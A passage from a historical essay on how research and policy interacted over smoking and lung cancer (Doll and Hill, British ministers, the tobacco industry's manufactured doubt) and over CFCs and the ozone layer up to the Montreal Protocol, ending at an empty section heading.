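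Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases. They matched each lung cancer patient with a patient of the same sex and about the same age, nearly always from the same hospital. Interviewers asked the patients how much they had smoked over their lives. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never been regular smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases. Among the men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer had recently smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those with other diseases.

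The interviewers usually knew which patients had lung cancer and might have questioned them harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could test this because 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. Those patients' recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease, so the interviewers' expectations had not produced the result. Doll and Hill also rejected the idea that the disease led people to smoke, since the habit had always come first. They could think of no common cause that would make people take up smoking and then give them cancer decades later. They concluded that smoking was "a factor, and an important factor" in the disease.

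Doll and Hill started with people who were already sick, so they could not directly measure a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer. They estimated that people over 45 who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day had about fifty times a non-smoker's risk, but they called the figure speculative. They did not know which substance in smoke might be responsible. One result was the opposite of what would be expected if smoking caused the disease: 62% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the other smokers. Some of the comparison patients also had heart and chest diseases that later research showed smoking can cause. These patients had probably smoked more than healthy people, which would have made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

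*Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), a British Medical Journal editorial in the same issue, found it difficult to suggest any further precautions that Doll and Hill could have taken, but noted a shortage of convincing experiments. It asked whether doctors should advise patients with smoker's cough to stop smoking, but did not answer.

Doll and Hill then extended the study to other parts of England. Simon (1953), reviewing *A Study of the Aetiology of Carcinoma of the Lung*, summarised the results for 1,465 matched pairs. Seven of the 1,357 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 61 of the 1,357 other men. These figures imply that male smokers ran about nine times the risk of non-smokers. The difference in inhaling was now small enough to be explained by chance. Doll and Hill still did not think that smoking could fully account for the higher death rate in towns.

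By then they were also tracking deaths among about 40,000 British doctors. They had recorded the doctors' smoking habits first, so later illness could not distort the doctors' memory of how much they smoked. The first results appeared in June 1954, four months after the British government announced its position.

### The minister's answer

The government's advisory committee on cancer considered the question for three years. In 1953 it received a critical report from Geoffrey Todd, a statistician at the Imperial Tobacco Company, and a panel under the Government Actuary examined both sides' evidence. The panel found a real association between smoking and lung cancer and a strong presumption that smoking was a cause.

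Iain Macleod, the health minister, gave the government's response in a written answer on 12 February 1954, printed in Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament. He reported the committee's view that there was a "strong presumption" that smoking caused cancer, and its advice that young people should be warned about heavy smoking. He then stressed that nobody had firm evidence of how smoking caused cancer or how much cancer it caused. The government would look to the results of further research "to determine future action". He also announced that tobacco companies had offered £250,000 for research and had agreed, on his advice, to give it to the Medical Research Council.

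This framing put research first, and cigarettes stayed on sale by default while the work continued. Macleod did not say what would prompt a decision. Six days later another minister told Parliament, according to Hansard, that the whole statistical investigation had cost about £7,000 and that lack of funds had not hampered it. The tobacco companies were offering about 36 times that amount.

Some of the further research could have changed a decision. If chemists had found one harmful substance in smoke, manufacturers might have removed it, and the government would have had a reason to prefer making cigarettes safer to reducing the number of smokers. The companies' gift was partly for research to find such a substance. But the government did not need to identify it before warning people, and a warning was cheap and easy to withdraw.

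### Why ministers held back

The government's files from these years, now open, show that it had several motives. *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection* (Berridge, 2006) found that tobacco tax supplied about 16% of central government revenue in 1950. Two weeks before his parliamentary answer, Macleod wrote to a Treasury colleague that "the Welfare State and much else is based on tobacco smoking". In March 1956 the health ministry's most senior official assured the Treasury that the best policy was "to keep the subject as quiet as we are allowed to". The next month Harold Macmillan, then finance minister, wrote in his diary that "it's the end of the Budget" if people really came to believe that smoking caused lung cancer.

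Air pollution worried ministers even more. In 1957 the Medical Research Council drafted a statement that smoking directly caused lung cancer and that polluted air might account for up to 30% of cases. Parliament had just passed a Clean Air Act that critics thought too weak, and a cabinet committee did not want to reopen the subject. It asked the council to reconsider, pointing out that Doll and Hill had found little difference in risk between non-smokers in London and in the countryside. The final version gave pollution a "relatively minor" role. In this case, political pressure led the council to put more of the blame on smoking.

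Ministers and officials also feared that publicity would cause "cancer phobia" and send healthy people to the expensive new health service. Many disliked telling adults how to live. R. A. Butler, a senior minister, warned in 1956 against "the odium of advising the general public on their personal tastes and habits" while the evidence was inconclusive. Smoking was so normal that the government gave pensioners tobacco tokens, and Hill himself kept cigarettes in his office for visitors.

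Some of the doubt was scientific. The chief medical officer, John Charles, broadly accepted the statistics in 1953 but wanted evidence that was not statistical. Doctors were used to proving the cause of an infection by finding a germ in every case, but some people with lung cancer had never smoked. Doll later gave the novelty of his methods as one reason for the resistance.

The most eminent critic was the statistician Ronald Fisher, who had helped develop the randomised trial. He advised the British manufacturers' research committee, but Berridge attributes his opposition partly to his objection to treating correlation as proof and partly to his libertarian politics. He attacked Doll and Hill only after an article in the *British Medical Journal* had called for discouraging people from smoking. Fisher emphasised the odd result on inhaling and suggested that inherited traits might make some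 people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer.

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues showed that if smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer that non-smokers have, and smoking itself has no effect, such a trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. Fisher's objection was reasonable in principle, but nobody had found a trait like that.

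### From acceptance to restriction

In June 1957 the government publicly accepted the Medical Research Council's conclusion that smoking caused lung cancer. This was, or was close to, the research result that Macleod had told Parliament to wait for. The government's main response was to encourage local councils to educate the public.

Doctors made the next push for action. George Godber, the deputy chief medical officer, thought a price rise would reduce smoking the most, but that the demand for it should come from outside government. He quietly encouraged the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body, to take up the subject. Its 1962 report, *Smoking and Health*, went beyond the question of cause and proposed higher taxes, limits on advertising, fewer sales to children and restrictions on smoking in public places. Policy had stalled while the ministry waited for the report, but the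 wait was fairly short and ended with specific proposals.

Enoch Powell, then health minister, had seen a draft and argued that the government could cut smoking as much as it liked by raising the tobacco tax, perhaps without losing revenue. Without a tax increase, he wrote, health education was "merely humbug". A committee of officials rejected the increase because it would hurt the poor, raise the cost of living and damage tobacco-growing countries such as Rhodesia. Lord Hailsham, who led the ministerial committee, told the manufacturers that ministers accepted the science but had no wish "to induce any catastrophic change in smoking habits".

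Cigarette advertisements disappeared from British television in 1965, under a new Labour government, and health warnings appeared on packets in 1971. Party politics only partly explains British tobacco policy. In 1968 Labour's health minister tried to outlaw the coupons that manufacturers put in cigarette packets, but his colleague Richard Crossman resisted because the bill would be unpopular before an election.

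Eleven years passed between Macleod's answer and the television ban. Ministers accepted in 1957 that smoking caused lung cancer, so uncertainty about the cause could have delayed policy for at most the first three years. The delay over the next eight had more to do with tax, elections and a belief that smoking was a private matter. More research on lung cancer would have done little to shorten it.

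### The American companies' promise

American manufacturers used the call for research differently. In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused cancer in mice, the heads of the largest companies met and agreed on a joint response with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) as an advertisement in 448 newspapers. The companies said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", directed by a respected scientist and advised by scientists with no stake in the industry.

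Macleod gave his answer less than six weeks later. He accepted that smoking was probably a cause, whereas the American companies used the promise of research to suggest that the question was wide open. A vice-president of Philip Morris went further that year, saying that if the company had any knowledge that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow". Kehoe had made much the same offer for leaded petrol in 1925. Neither man specified what evidence would be enough, and in each case the seller would judge it.

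The new committee hired Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist, to run its scientific programme. In 1960 he testified in a lawsuit that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. It had also sponsored no studies of disease in human populations, and Little refused to fund animal experiments because he thought they revealed nothing about people. He had ruled out most ways of finding out whether smoking was dangerous. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the committee's successor, only one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health.

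Much of these scientists' research was sound work on other subjects. Studies of other causes of cancer were useful to medicine and also helped the companies argue that lung cancer had many causes. The British industry was more detached from the work it paid for. When Little visited in 1956, he reported that the British companies did not know what the Medical Research Council had funded with their gift.

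Company scientists were less doubtful in private. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist met researchers inside and outside the industry in North America, and reported that all but one of them believed smoking caused the disease. A company lawyer recalled that many executives in 1953 expected the charge to prove false. The first denials may therefore have been partly sincere, though sincerity becomes a less plausible explanation with each later year.

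In a 1972 memorandum, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described a strategy the industry had followed for nearly twenty years. It consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending people's right to smoke, and presenting objective research as the only way to settle the question. He thought this had worked well in the courts and in politics but was failing with the public. Companies also limited their own research. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, an analysis of papers from the manufacturer Brown and Williamson and its parent company, found that lawyers steered scientists away from some lines of research, and pointed out that a company with honest doubts about the danger would have had no reason to fear the results.

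In August 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the tobacco companies in the Department of Justice's civil racketeering case. She found "overwhelming evidence" that they had broken the law, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*, and ordered them to publish corrections and stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar". *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes her finding that over about fifty years various companies "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research", partly to protect themselves in lawsuits and partly to avoid regulation.

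The ruling is strong evidence of motive, but it does not show how long the companies delayed regulation. Legislators from tobacco-growing states would have opposed restrictions anyway, and nearly half of American adults smoked. In a Gallup poll in January 1954, the month of the advertisement, 41% of Americans already said that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared how the tobacco industry and four other industries and organisations manufactured doubt. They counted 28 tactics, and all five groups had used five of them, including attacking the design of unwelcome studies and recruiting respected supporters. But they chose groups already known for deception and did not compare them with honest ones. Honest scientists also criticise study designs and seek respected allies, so the tactics alone cannot show that doubt is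 manufactured, and internal papers like Panzer's are better evidence.

### The Surgeon General's committee

In 1962 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General, appointed ten scientists to decide whether smoking was dangerous. He let the tobacco industry, health charities and government agencies strike names from the list of candidates, and excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the question. This made it hard for the industry to dismiss their findings as the work of campaigners.

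The committee reviewed existing research and conducted no new experiments. Its members examined evidence that included seven studies of more than a million men in total. They asked whether the association between smoking and disease was strong and consistent, whether smoking came before the disease, and whether the association fitted what else was known. After fourteen months, in January 1964, they concluded that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men and was a hazard serious enough "to warrant appropriate remedial action". Terry had left the decision about what action to take for a separate, later stage.

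Much of this evidence was several years old. Terry's predecessor, Leroy Burney, had said in 1957 and 1959 that the evidence implicated smoking, but no law had followed. A single official's opinion was easier to ignore than the unanimous report of a committee whose members the industry had been able to veto.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, responded within months by ordering warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress replaced that order with a 1965 labelling law, which required a mild warning on packets from January 1966 but blocked any requirement for warnings in advertisements until 1969. The industry had accepted this weak law partly to avoid a stronger rule. Even so, a review with a narrow question and a short timetable had led to a binding law in about a year and a half, an outcome the industry's open-ended research programme was never likely to produce.

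### How honest studies can mislead

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to show how companies can deceive policymakers without faking results. In the model, scientists test an uncertain option and share their results. Policymakers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on only the studies that happen to support the wrong conclusion. Everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

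An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose half of all patients with a certain cough improve if they keep smoking. If they quit, either 60% or 40% improve, and a policymaker thinks there is a 25% chance that 60% is right, or odds of 1 to 3. The policymaker multiplies these odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for every patient who quits and improves, and divides them by 1.5 for every patient who quits and does not.

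In fact 60% is right. Ten scientists each study ten patients who quit, and the numbers who improve are 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 4. In total, 60 patients improve and 40 do not, so the full evidence multiplies the odds that 60% is right by 1.5 twenty times, or by about 3,300 overall. But suppose the policymaker reads only one of the studies in which six patients improved, and a tobacco company then sends her the two in which only four did. Her odds fall from 1:3 to about 1:7.

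The company can also run its own studies. If it studies fifty patients one at a time, about twenty will not improve. It can cancel the evidence from all hundred patients in the scientists' studies by publishing only those twenty cases.

| What the policymaker reads | Her confidence that quitting helps |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% |
| One typical study | 43% |
| One typical study and the two unfavourable ones | 13% |
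| All ten studies | 99.9% |
| All ten studies and the company's twenty selected cases | 25% |

Larger studies give a propagandist fewer misleading results to select from. If the true rate of improvement is 60%, a study of ten patients has a 17% chance of finding that fewer than half improved, but a study of a hundred has a chance of less than 2%. In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, policymakers were hardest to mislead when they listened to many scientists, the studies were large and the true effect was strong. Adding more scientists did not always help, because if policymakers still listened to the same few, the extra studies gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. A longer scientific debate could also help the propagandist by allowing more time to distribute those results. A call for more small studies can therefore make policymakers' beliefs less accurate,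 even if every study is done honestly.

The model's policymakers are rather naive, since they never ask who sent a study or whether others are missing. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot prove what happened with tobacco. Their results also suggest that, by the late 1950s, a policymaker who read the main studies should have been very hard to mislead by selection alone, because smoking raised the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and the studies were enormous. The strategy probably worked better on people who saw only newspaper reports, and on officials who insisted on laboratory proof, since laboratory results were more mixed.

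Funding can also bias a field without corrupting any researchers. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe drugs that doctors once prescribed to prevent fatal heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats. Some researchers measured whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks, while others measured whether patients lived longer, which took years. Drug companies funded the first group, who had held their views before the money arrived. The funded researchers published more, trained more students and gained influence. A large trial in 1989 then showed that the drugs increased deaths.

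Suppose that ten laboratories each run 75 trials a year, and two of them use a method biased in a product's favor. Those two produce 20% of the trials. If the manufacturer pays for another 100 trials a year at each of them, their share rises to 37%. New researchers tend to learn their methods from the most productive laboratories. Suppose one of the other eight laboratories then closes and is replaced by a new one that uses the biased method. If the manufacturer pays for another 100 trials a year there too, the biased method accounts for half of all trials.

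In Holman and Bruner's simulations, this kind of funding made a community of truth-seeking scientists less likely to settle on the better treatment. Public grants made matters worse when they went to the most productive scientists, because industry money had helped make those scientists productive. Grants did more good when the public funder ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants. The effect disappeared if all the scientists used equally reliable methods. Tobacco companies could not take over the field in this way, because public bodies and cancer charities paid for the large studies of smokers.

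### Denial, delay and the evidence of the time

Historians disagree about how much of the delay was deliberate. David Pollock, a former director of the British campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, called his 1999 history of the British case *Denial and Delay*. The American historian Allan Brandt testified for the US government in the racketeering case that scientists had reached a consensus by the mid-1950s and that only the companies sustained the controversy. Berridge objects that Pollock's kind of history sorts people into heroes and villains and assumes that the truth was obvious to everyone at the time. In her account, officials in the 1950s faced an unfamiliar kind of evidence and had many other concerns. A group of historians led by Colin Talley argued that a legitimate scientific controversy lasted until 1964. Two of them had worked for the tobacco industry's lawyers, though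 they later withdrew their support for its legal position.

Berridge's reading fits the years up to early 1954 best. The main evidence came from studies of people who were already ill, the result on inhaling was puzzling, and nobody had yet published a large study that followed healthy smokers. A minister could reasonably hesitate to restrict a habit shared by most British men. His failure to run a national warning campaign is harder to defend, because his own advisers had asked for a warning to the young, and such a warning would have done little harm if they were wrong.

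The case for waiting weakened quickly from mid-1954. That year, the findings of two large studies that followed smokers and non-smokers, one British and one American, matched those of the hospital studies. By 1956 Doll and Hill had recorded 84 lung cancer deaths among male doctors, with the death rate rising steadily with the amount smoked. "Delay" fairly describes the advice given that year by the official who wanted to keep the subject quiet. It also describes the British government's policy after June 1957, although ministers were no longer denying anything. Berridge is right that ministers had several motives and that the industry did not dictate their decisions. In 1962 they consulted the manufacturers after settling the main policy.

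In the United States, the evidence that the industry's denial was deliberate grows stronger over the same period. Some executives may have believed their own advertisement in 1954. But in 1962 Alan Rodgman, a senior chemist at R. J. Reynolds, described the evidence against smoking in an internal report as "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side as "scant". The next year the company told a schoolteacher in a letter that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease.

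## Chlorofluorocarbons: controls agreed while the science was unsettled

In 1976, American agencies decided to take chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) out of spray cans because of a prediction from laboratory chemistry, before anyone had observed any damage from the gases. By contrast, lung cancer was already killing thousands of people a year when British ministers first discussed a warning about cigarettes. In 1987, most industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, while scientists were still arguing about how much harm the gases did.

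CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. General Motors developed them around 1930 under Thomas Midgley, who had earlier defended leaded petrol. They replaced refrigerants that were dangerous in a kitchen. *Fluorocarbons*, the US Food and Drug Administration's 1978 environmental statement by Hoffmann and Klauder, notes that ethylene was flammable, sulphur dioxide was toxic and corrosive, and ammonia was all three. CFCs had none of these faults, and in the 1950s they also became the standard propellant for spray cans. A hasty ban on every use could therefore have caused harm too.

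### The predicted reaction

The British scientist James Lovelock had found one of the gases in the air over the Atlantic, far from any source, in amounts which suggested that nearly all of it ever released was still there. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would eventually happen to it. They published their answer in June 1974:

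1. CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, and rain does not wash them out. Over years they drift up to the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the world's ozone.
2. Ultraviolet light that is too energetic to reach the ground splits the CFC molecule there and frees a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
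4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and loses its own to it: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine atom is then free to attack more ozone.

Because chlorine survives the reaction, a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, an article on the policy dispute, gives a figure of about 10,000 ozone molecules destroyed per chlorine molecule. Ozone makes up only one part in four million of the stratosphere, but it absorbs nearly all the sunlight in the range that harms living things. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer, and crops and sea life might suffer.

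Laboratory measurements supported the individual reactions, but an unknown reaction might have tied up the chlorine, or an unknown process might have removed CFCs before they reached the ozone layer. Scientists also could not check the result by measuring ozone in the atmosphere. According to Resources, they estimated in 1976 that past emissions had destroyed about 0.5% of the ozone, while natural fluctuations could reach 5% in either direction.

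Waiting for a visible loss would also have been risky. The gases stay in the atmosphere for decades, and some for a century or more, so ozone would stay depleted long after emissions stopped. In terms of the earlier worked example, the lasting damage *D* was potentially large.

### A study with a deadline

In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) records that the group cited a Harvard prediction of a 10% loss of ozone within 15 years. The predicted loss was much faster than in most later estimates.

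The government set up a task force in January 1975, and the National Academy of Sciences, which advises it on science, began a study that March. In June, the task force said that the government should restrict the gases unless new evidence removed the cause for concern, and that agencies should start writing rules if the Academy confirmed the task force's assessment. It said the restrictions could reasonably take effect by January 1978. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* (1975), a law-journal article, describes the proposal as ending all uses that released the two main CFCs unless someone produced concrete proof against the theory within two and a half years.

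This was an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated action if stated evidence appears. It also put the burden of proof on the industry, since inconclusive research would lead to restrictions. But the default in the meantime favoured the industry, and the pending study delayed action. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused a petition in 1975 because the Academy had not finished, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission refused another because it could not tell whether the theory was correct.

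The research could have changed the decision. Early in 1976 chemists realised that some chlorine would combine with nitrogen compounds to form chlorine nitrate, which does not attack ozone. Some calculations then put the expected ozone loss near zero, and the Academy postponed its report to examine the problem.

In its report of 13 September 1976, the Academy expected that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, with a likely range of 2% to 20%. Hoffmann and Klauder quote its conclusion that selective regulation was "almost certain to be necessary at some time and to some degree of completeness". The Academy nevertheless advised the government to delay the decision for a year or two while scientists finished measurements already under way, and then to regulate if an eventual loss of more than a few percentage points was still a major possibility.

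According to Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation*, John Tukey, the statistician who chaired the committee, said that "not more than two years should be allowed", and less if the science became clear sooner. He contrasted this with the industry's position that the government should wait two years in any case.

The Academy had also estimated that halving world emissions in 1979 instead of 1977 would make the loss of ozone at any later date greater by at most one-sixth of 1%. A rough check supports this. Ozone would at first decline by about 0.1% a year, so halving emissions two years earlier would prevent a loss of about 2 × 0.05%, or 0.1%. Resources reports that the Academy estimated the effect on health at perhaps fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later.

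The case for waiting was therefore good, because the delay was short and did little harm, and the measurements were likely to be informative. But American agencies thought the case for acting was better. Hoffmann and Klauder explain that officials accepted the value of further study, but saw "negligible benefit" in non-essential sprays that were mainly a convenience. In the worked example's terms, the yearly loss *B* from a restriction was so small that even a modest risk justified one.

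Denis Howell, a British environment minister, drew a different lesson from the same report. On 3 November 1976 he told Parliament that the Academy had concluded more research was needed before anyone could decide whether to regulate the sprays, and that this agreed closely with Britain's own position (Hansard, 1976). In fact, the Academy had little doubt that some regulation would be necessary, but left open its timing and severity.

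### The spray-can ban

The FDA and the EPA announced in October 1976 that they would phase out non-essential CFC sprays. The task force argued that starting to write the rules was "not inconsistent" with the Academy's advice, and the timing supports this. The agencies issued final rules in March 1978, and the first stage took effect on 15 October, 25 months after the Academy's report. Research and rule-making proceeded at the same time. If officials had waited two years to begin, the same process would have lasted until about 1980.

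EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) sets out the three stages of the ban. Companies had to stop making the gases for most sprays in October and stop filling cans with them in December. From April 1979 they could no longer ship existing stocks between states, though shops could sell what they had. The agencies exempted uses they considered essential, including some medical inhalers and aircraft maintenance products. They postponed a decision on refrigerators and air conditioners.

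The ban was cheap partly because much of the shift away from CFCs had already happened. Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of spray products, gave up CFCs in June 1975, and Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. EPA figures show that American emissions from spray cans fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. But the alternatives had drawbacks. Hydrocarbons cost less but were highly flammable, and mechanical pumps did not spray as finely or evenly.

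### The estimates rise and fall

The Academy kept revising its forecast. New measurements of how quickly the relevant gases react changed the models' results substantially, as the table shows. Each figure is the eventual ozone loss if emissions stayed constant, though the reports did not all assume the same level of emissions.

| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone | Policy around that time |
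|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | United States begins to phase out CFC sprays |
| 1979 | 16.5% | In 1980 the EPA proposes a freeze on all CFC production |
| 1982 | 5–9% | The American freeze has stalled |
| 1984 | 2–4% | International talks are deadlocked |

The EPA's proposed freeze stalled after Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, a year before the Academy published its lower figure, so the falling estimates in the table do not fully explain why it stalled. Reagan had campaigned against regulation, and refrigerants and foams were harder to replace than spray propellants. The lower estimates then made it easier to leave the proposal alone. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes around the same time.

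The European Community had taken only mild action in 1980. It required a 30% cut in CFC use in spray cans from the 1976 level and capped its members' capacity to produce the two main CFCs. The cap was well above what their factories were making, so production could still grow. World output of these gases had fallen since 1974 but began to rise again after 1982 as industry found more uses for them in cooling, foam and electronics.

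The low estimate of 1984 was badly misleading, because ozone loss over Antarctica was already severe while the predicted loss was falling. The models covered reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of ice particles, which matter greatly in the extreme cold above Antarctica. Researchers had measured the known reactions more accurately without learning that an important one was missing.

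### The convention, the hole and the protocol

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them mainly to research, monitoring and information exchange, and set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted a worldwide ban on most CFC sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side had already adopted the measure it proposed.

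The convention could easily have become a substitute for a decision on controls, but the conference also told the United Nations Environment Programme to reopen talks on them, with the aim of agreeing a protocol by 1987. The negotiators then had a target date, though they were not obliged to reach an agreement.

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had dropped sharply every spring. Average October levels had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, to about 200 by 1984. British scientists had measured ozone there since the 1950s, so they had a reliable record of normal levels. The committee that considered leaded petrol in 1959 had no such record for lead.

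Farman suspected chlorine, but other scientists proposed solar activity or winds bringing up air that contained little ozone. Expeditions in 1986 produced evidence for chlorine without settling the matter. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the delegates therefore left the ozone hole out of their formal case for controls and relied on the older theory of slow worldwide loss. A large international assessment published in 1986 had made that theory more worrying by considering what would happen if CFC use kept growing. The Academy's 2–4% estimate had assumed no growth, but at 3% a year, emissions would double in about 23 years.

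Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), its main terms were a cut in certain CFCs to 50% of 1986 levels by 1998 and a freeze in 1992 on halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. The parties also agreed to restrict trade in the gases with countries that did not join, so a producer could not escape the limits by moving to one.

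As delegates finished their work in Montreal, American research aircraft were flying from southern Chile into the ozone hole. Their instruments showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. NASA announced the preliminary results about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 a panel of more than a hundred scientists concluded that chlorine from man-made gases was the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone had declined over the populated northern latitudes.

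The ozone hole probably still influenced the agreement. Newspapers showed satellite pictures of it, and delegates would have known about it even if they left it out of their formal arguments. But the negotiators did not wait for scientists to explain it.

### A treaty built for revision

The 1987 cuts were too small to stop CFCs from accumulating in the atmosphere. Suppose that a gas survives there for 100 years on average, so that about 1% of it disappears each year, and that the atmosphere already holds 15 times what industry emits annually. Natural processes then remove only 15% as much as industry adds, so governments would have to cut emissions by 85% to stop the gas from accumulating. A 50% cut would only slow the accumulation. The real lifetimes differ, but the longer-lived CFCs were not far from this example.

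The negotiators had included a way to correct such mistakes. Beginning in 1990, and at least every four years afterwards, the parties had to review the controls against current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and convene expert panels at least a year before each review. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes the scientific assessments as direct input to the Protocol.

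The voting rules made revision easier. If the parties could not reach consensus on deeper cuts in a gas already on the list, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption could adopt them. The new cuts bound every party, even those that had voted against them. Adding a gas to the list was harder, because each country had to ratify the change. The 50% cut would also happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, with two-thirds of the consumption, voted to stop it, so continued disagreement would lead to lower production.

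In 1989, the scientists warned that atmospheric chlorine would at least double over the next century even if every country obeyed the 1987 rules. The technical panel, which included engineers from companies that used CFCs, judged that year that countries could eliminate at least 95% of the main CFCs by 2000.

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000 and added two widely used solvents to the list. They also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, which India and China had made a condition of joining. In 1992 they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996. Governments later tried a similar plan for climate change, starting with a general convention and adding binding cuts later, but it was much less successful.

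CFC controls came quickly, judged by the four dates used for the earlier cases. The first credible warning came in June 1974 and the official call for study in early 1975. The first binding national rules followed in early 1978, when Sweden passed a law against CFC sprays in January and the American agencies issued their rules in March. The step from study to binding rule thus took about three years, compared with 48 for leaded petrol. The main control came in 1990.

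### Other reasons for the success

CFCs were easier to control than many pollutants, so research may deserve less credit than the chronology suggests. The common explanation that substitutes were available holds for spray cans in 1976, but in 1987 no company was ready to sell large amounts of a replacement for the main CFC refrigerant. The prospect of controls gave companies a reason to develop one. Many electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water-based products instead of CFCs, or change their soldering so the boards needed no cleaning.

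The industry was also small. The EPA counted only five American producers in 1978, which made negotiation and enforcement simpler. But there were also few producers throughout the early 1980s, when policy hardly changed, so their small number does not explain why action stopped and later resumed.

DuPont's interests did change, and in 1986 it announced its support for international limits on CFCs. American producers had already lost most of the spray-can market and faced the threat of further rules at home, because a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council had led to a court-approved deadline for the EPA to decide on them by late 1987. A treaty would at least bind their European competitors. Time's *Help for the ozone layer* reported that an American rule halving output could even bring the companies a windfall, since prices might surge until substitutes arrived.

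DuPont did not necessarily plan the ban for profit. In the mid-1970s it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. In early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after the scientific panel reported on the ozone hole, the company said it would stop making CFCs altogether. Kehoe and Philip Morris had made similar promises about lead and tobacco, but DuPont did not control the research that would test its promise, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

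Skin cancer made voters care about a remote chemical reaction. It was the first human harm that Russell Train, the head of the EPA, mentioned when he opened a public meeting on the spray-can proposal in December 1976 (Train 1976, *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). But fear of cancer cannot by itself explain the difference between the American and British responses, because fair-skinned Britons faced the same danger and their government chose to wait.

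American leadership, which was partly self-interested, accounts for more of the agreement. EPA economists estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from deaths avoided over more than a century, at a cost of about $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the same cuts would have brought it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, a stronger reason to control a pollutant alone than most countries ever have. These totals depend heavily on how the economists valued lives far in the future, but the benefits would have exceeded the cost even at much lower values.

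Two standard histories differ in emphasis. Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) gives much of the credit to American leadership, to Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, and to close cooperation between scientists and diplomats. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on the official assessments. It argues that they settled some scientific questions authoritatively, which left opponents less room to object, and that the technical panels later spread knowledge of how to do without CFCs. Parson's account fits particularly well with the period after 1987, when the parties tightened the rules faster than almost anyone had expected. The effect of the 1986 assessment on the 1987 agreement is hard to separate from that of the American pressure that accompanied it.

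### The ozone layer since

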